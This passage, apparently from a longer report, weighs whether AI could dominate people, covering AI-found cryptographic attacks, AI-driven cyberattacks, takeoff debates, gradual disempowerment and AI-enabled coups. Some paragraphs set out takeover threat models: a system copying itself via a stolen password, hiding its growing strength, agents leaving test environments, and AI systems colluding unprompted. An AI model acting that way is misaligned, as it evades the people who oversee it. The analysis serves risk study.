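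The operators outmanoeuvred some editors and school officials, which is the second grade of dominance. But the people directing the campaigns chose the aims and did most of the work, so the episode is better evidence of what people can do with AI assistance than of what an AI could do to people.

### Mathematics and cryptography

AI's clearest victories over experts have come in mathematics. OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on 8 September 2026, shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, because a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce the solution. If all of them worked throughout, that adds up to about a century of continuous work. Klainerman estimates that the computing cost many millions of dollars.

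How much the agents relied on human ideas is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Klainerman thinks that proving theorems, however hard, is not the heart of mathematics. His example is equations of the fifth degree. In the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots could solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why in terms of the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman sees no evidence yet that AI can do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would produce new conjectures and useful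 definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

This dispute matters less for the question of dominance than it does for mathematicians. A machine that found a way into a bank's computers would not need an elegant theory of why it worked. But proving a theorem about fluids gives little power over anyone. OpenAI gained prestige from the proof and perhaps some customers. Mathematicians have always been far better at mathematics than presidents and generals, but this has not allowed them to rule over those leaders.

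HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software comes from its stated sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

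Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 steps. Halving the key's strength to 64 bits cuts this to about 2^64 steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer and could be within reach of a well-funded attacker.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery gave Anthropic no power over anyone. If a government or company had found such a flaw after the scheme was in wide use and kept it secret, it might have been able to forge software updates that millions of computers would accept. Superior skill at a task can therefore let a rival outmanoeuvre people who depend on something without knowing that the rival can break it. Open review before adoption removes much of that danger, and AI systems can help with the review.

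### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Attackers can get into most systems without a discovery of that kind. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* explains that the attackers took software that organisations use to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks knocked services offline or broke into systems.

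The NCSC found that the methods had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but were not new. The tools search for systems that are publicly accessible from the internet and try lists of weak passwords on them. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations have allowed to build up over years, some of which might once have gone unnoticed for years more but are now found within minutes.

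The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests that the tools have limited power, but many organisations remain vulnerable because they still do not use strong passwords and install updates, despite decades of advice from security agencies. Leela likewise won often at rook odds, but only because its opponents made mistakes.

The cyberattacks are the best evidence here for the second grade of dominance, because the victims were trying to keep intruders out. People were using the AI, as in the influence campaigns, although AI companies have separately disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments. None of the attacks came close to producing a decisive strategic advantage.

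Attacks can also be numerous without being serious. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, gave that figure for nationally significant incidents in Britain at its annual conference earlier in the year. The rate had been fairly steady since the previous October, and most of the incidents came from hostile governments.

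The NCSC had largely foreseen the rise. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's 2025 forecast that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of threat. The NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that finds and exploits software flaws, but the autumn attackers mostly did not use such AI.

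Defenders can use the same technology. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, suggests using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. Whether this helps depends on who acts first. An organisation that uses AI to search its network for weak passwords can change them before an attacker's tool finds them, but a small company with no security staff may never run the search.

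### Why stronger systems could differ

AI systems may soon succeed at tasks they now fail. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes an April 2026 letter in which British ministers warned businesses that the cyber abilities of leading AI systems were doubling roughly every four months, up from every eight months previously. The warning was based on tests by the AI Security Institute. Abilities grow eightfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with almost threefold at the slower one. At the faster rate, a year-old test result describes a much weaker system than the one an attacker could now use.

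The autumn attackers were not using the strongest systems available. Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK months before the NCSC described attacks that used no new methods. Those attacks lacked new methods because of what the attackers had access to and how little they needed, so they don't show the limit of what AI can do.

Today's successes may not grow in step with the systems' abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that there may be hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and that a more persuasive system still has to get their attention. People and institutions also adapt. Quiz takers trusted Claude less once they had caught it out, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme. A much stronger system would face people who had already dealt with many weaker ones.

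The records also cover one ability at a time, whereas in Bostrom's takeover scenario a single system combines these abilities over a long period to pursue its own goal. It might talk an employee into revealing a password, use the password to copy itself to other computers, and earn money there to pay more helpers. Success at each part would not prove that a system could carry out the whole plan undetected, since every new helper or stolen password gives someone a chance to notice. But a system that was only moderately good at each part might achieve more by combining them than we would expect from the separate tests.

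## Competition between many AI systems and developers

A machine that combined persuasion, research and hacking would still face other machines, and people with machines of their own. It could not dominate the world while a rival could restrain it. People have long disagreed about whether one system or developer could get so far ahead that no rival could do so.

### Whether an explosion would stay in one place

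In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would be local, with one small project outgrowing the rest of the world, or would spread through the economy as many projects improved together. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a live debate on the same themes in June 2011 and a post by Hanson in 2014.

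Hanson expected a gradual transition, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. In Hanson's view, most progress comes from small improvements that people make in many places and then sell, copy or publish. A project working in isolation would have to outpace everyone else combined. Suppose it does 1 per cent of the world's AI research, and a breakthrough makes it ten times as productive. It would still do only about a tenth as much research as everyone else combined.

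Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects would share their progress. Companies can buy each other's parts, but AI systems with different designs might not be able to exchange knowledge. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced abilities that chimpanzees could not acquire by trading with us. A few deep insights in one laboratory might have a similar effect, especially if the resulting system could redesign itself.

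AI's history since then partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Progress has come from large companies that spend billions on chips and hire one another's staff, and when one develops a new ability, its rivals usually match it within months, much as Hanson expected. But one general method of training has produced systems that write code, prove theorems and argue about politics. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's expectation that AI would need a vast store of separately built tools and knowledge. Neither position has been properly tested, because AI systems do not yet improve themselves without people.

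### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that whether one project completes the takeoff alone depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Rivals have typically needed between a few months and a few years to match an important strategic technology. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasted days, the leading project would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, many projects would go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if it lasted months.

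A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not try to rule the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders hold back for reasons that a machine might not share, such as moral scruples, dislike of risk, and the need for cooperation from officials and soldiers. The American monopoly was also much less than a decisive advantage, because the country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could not have conquered the Soviet Union with them. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what people would do with a larger lead.

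Bostrom's singleton could be a machine, a tyrant or a democratic world government, as long as it was strong enough to prevent any challenge. He thought a singleton could solve problems that competing powers cannot, such as arms races. The danger is that nobody could correct it if its goals were bad.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If ability doubles every T months and a rival follows the same path L months later, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as able as the rival. The same lead in months can therefore be trivial or enormous, depending on T.

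| Ability doubles every | One-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Month | 1.2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Week | 2 times | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, even if the time lag between them never grew.

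The ratio of the leader's ability to its rival's equals the leader's own growth over the length of its lead, so a large ratio takes time to build up. Suppose a leader with a three-month lead has been doubling its ability once a year and suddenly starts doubling it every week. After two weeks it is about 4.6 times as able as its rival, and a rival or government that noticed the change in that time could still respond. The leader would become about 8,000 times as able only by keeping up the weekly doubling for three months, despite the delays for chips, experiments and training that limit any intelligence explosion.

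The formula also assumes that the follower moves no faster than the leader did, but followers often do, because they know what works and can copy it. The formula gives a ratio of ability, which can differ from the ratio of power.

### The gaps of late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly followers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

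Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking, which matters more for dominance than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about four months overall in May 2026, but six to seven months in cyber in October. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

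At recent rates of progress, these gaps put the leading models ahead by a factor of about two or less. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 5.7 months. Open models are also 5.7 months behind, so the leaders can handle tasks about twice as long. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months for general tasks and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which puts the leaders ahead by a factor of about 1.7. Open models had a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months and would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued.

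A twofold lead is far from a decisive strategic advantage. But as Raschka acknowledges, these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. If the leader had a model four months ahead of anything public, and Kimi's developer had no better unreleased model, the true gap would be about seven months. Followers also learn from released models, partly by training on their answers. If leading companies stopped releasing their best systems, rivals would have less to copy and the gap could grow.

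A developer may also have a model but lack the machines to run it. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. A developer with a model as good as the leader's but a hundredth of the chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies, and might be unable to stop the leader.

### What might hold a leader back

Other AI systems could watch a leading one, look for flaws in its work and defend the computers it tried to attack. Drexler argues that it would be hard for many systems with different tasks and little shared memory to conspire against people. But systems can collude without agreeing to. In a 2020 experiment, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish any price cut by temporarily cutting their own prices,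 although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Collusion might be easier still between copies of a single model, and if the copies share the same goals, having many of them check one another adds little protection.

States are a different kind of check because they control territory, police and armies, so they can seize a data centre or cut off its power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing. They expect the threat to deter such attempts, as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attacks. Deterrence would fail if a project advanced too quickly for rivals to notice, or if it looked like ordinary commercial research until it was too late to stop.

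Trade might give a superior machine a reason to leave people in peace, through what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 chip designs or 10 meals, and a person can produce either one design or five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both can gain if the machine designs chips and trades some of its designs for the person's meals.

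Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to sell, but not that they can live on the proceeds. If someone can run another machine that makes 10 meals an hour for $1 an hour, each meal costs 10 cents, and a person who makes five meals an hour can earn at most 50 cents an hour. In Hanson's 2001 model *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make human workers more valuable, but wages fall with the price of computers once machines can replace the workers. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising as long as enough tasks remain that only people can do, but they collapse if machines can do everything.

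Horses show what can happen to workers whose labour is worth less than their upkeep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960. People have protections that horses lacked, because they own property and vote. In Hanson's model, people who own shares in the machines grow rich as wages fall. Their survival depends on whether the machines, and whoever controls them, continue to respect property rights.

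A machine that could take what it wanted might not bother to trade. The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war shows how much people could keep. Two sides can either divide something worth 1 or fight over it. If the machine would win with probability p but lose c in the fighting, it will accept any deal that gives it at least p − c. People can keep the rest, up to 1 − p + c. If the machine had a 60 per cent chance of winning and a loss of 0.1 from fighting, people could keep up to half. With a 99 per cent chance and a loss of 0.01, they could keep up to 2 per cent. If the machine had made the economy a hundred times larger, people might still live well on that share, since it would be twice the size of the whole old economy.

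The larger problem in Fearon's model is that a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. People who foresaw this would have a reason to shut the machine down early, and the machine would have a reason to hide its growing strength.

Hanson argues that if many machines need laws to protect their property from one another, they will hesitate to rob humans, because this would weaken the laws they all depend on. History only partly supports this. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but the federal government expelled the Cherokee six years later anyway, and thousands died. This did not undermine property law among the settlers. Laws protect the weak when someone strong has a reason to enforce them, or when the strong cannot easily make an exception.

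### Displacement without conquest

People could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose their practical reason to look after people, and competition favours the institutions that rely on people least.

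They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue. A government that does not depend on taxing its citizens' work has less reason to educate or listen to them. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can spend it on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and people who have lost their economic power are less able to resist.

Ryan Greenblatt and others doubt that competition could cause people to lose control if each AI system did what its user wanted. People could ask their systems whether they were losing control and what to do about it, then act on the advice. This is a good objection if people are free to act, but a company may see where competition is leading and still be unable to stop without losing its customers, just as fishermen can understand overfishing and continue to overfish. Good advice would help companies negotiate a common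 limit, but they would still need someone to enforce it.

The argument is also weak on ownership. Shareholders can live on the profits of companies that employ nobody, and voters can tax those profits while elections still matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore depends on political institutions weakening as well as wages falling. The oil states show that this can happen, but Norway remained a democracy after discovering oil. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, so it may matter which comes first.

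### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, which is that if AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, more people would die if it were not allowed to decide. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to hand decisions to AI.

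Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman has called such a handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei opposed the first even if AI would govern more efficiently, and supported the second in many cases. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. Castro observes that Altman's position resembles the one Amodei says he holds.

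Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but less so for many tasks together. A minister still formally governs when he or she signs whatever economic plan an AI system recommends because no official can judge it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a society could reach this point one task at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

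Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies reject a handover but have no workable alternative, and that the only safe alternative he knows is not to build superintelligence. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offer a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control. The limits would work only if other developers accepted them too.

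### Domination by the people in control

A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could let them dominate everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. AI soldiers and officials might never refuse to take part in a coup, as human helpers can. In August 1991, a Soviet coup collapsed after commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament.

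Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to the leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and governments then adopt. Or a few people in a company could have sole access to its most capable models. Inspecting models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the same systems would make this harder.

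This danger does not require a machine with goals of its own, so solving alignment would not remove it and could make it worse. It is also a reason to want several competing developers. OpenAI's essay similarly says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But the more actors have powerful systems, the harder it is to ensure that all of them are careful.

### Whether competition makes the singularity unavoidable

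Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. He wrote that even if every government feared the singularity, automation has such great economic and military advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge gave no deadline, so a delay cannot refute his claim. The only way to test it is to look at how much restraint competitors have shown so far.

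*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure on competing teams to reduce safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without risking defeat is then equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If a rival's victory is worth half as much to each team as its own, that level doubles, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

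In this model, close rivals make the race more dangerous but also make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The teams do better if they mind losing less, and agreements to share the benefits might bring this about.

AI companies showed some restraint in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

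On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start.

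The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it throughout a takeoff, and that Amodei's proposal to require a wait of 60 to 90 days by law would delay it by about two months.

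These estimates come from a model of a process that has not happened, but they show why the length of a pause can be a misleading guide to how much it slows a company. A company can stop one training run for six weeks and lose far less than six weeks of progress. Stopping the research itself would slow it far more. Anthropic has made a milder form of Vinge's argument, that a pause by one company would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is".

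Competition can also make developers more cautious. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

Governments have so far behaved much as Vinge predicted. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore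 probably require an international agreement.

The ban on biological weapons shows that such agreements can work, but imperfectly. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a 1972 treaty that banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

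Vinge was right about biological weapons to the extent that American restraint let the Soviet Union get ahead. But this lead did not make the Soviet Union dominant, because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Most other countries never built biological weapons. AI would be harder to give up than biological weapons because it is profitable. It may be easier to inspect, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, while a weapons laboratory can be disguised as a vaccine factory.

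Vinge's argument also requires that whoever builds a superintelligence first will benefit. If the machine escaped its makers' control, they would lose along with everyone else. Governments that expected this would have no reason to race, although each would still need to trust that the others expected it too. They would have more reason to race if they expected to control the machine, even if they were wrong.
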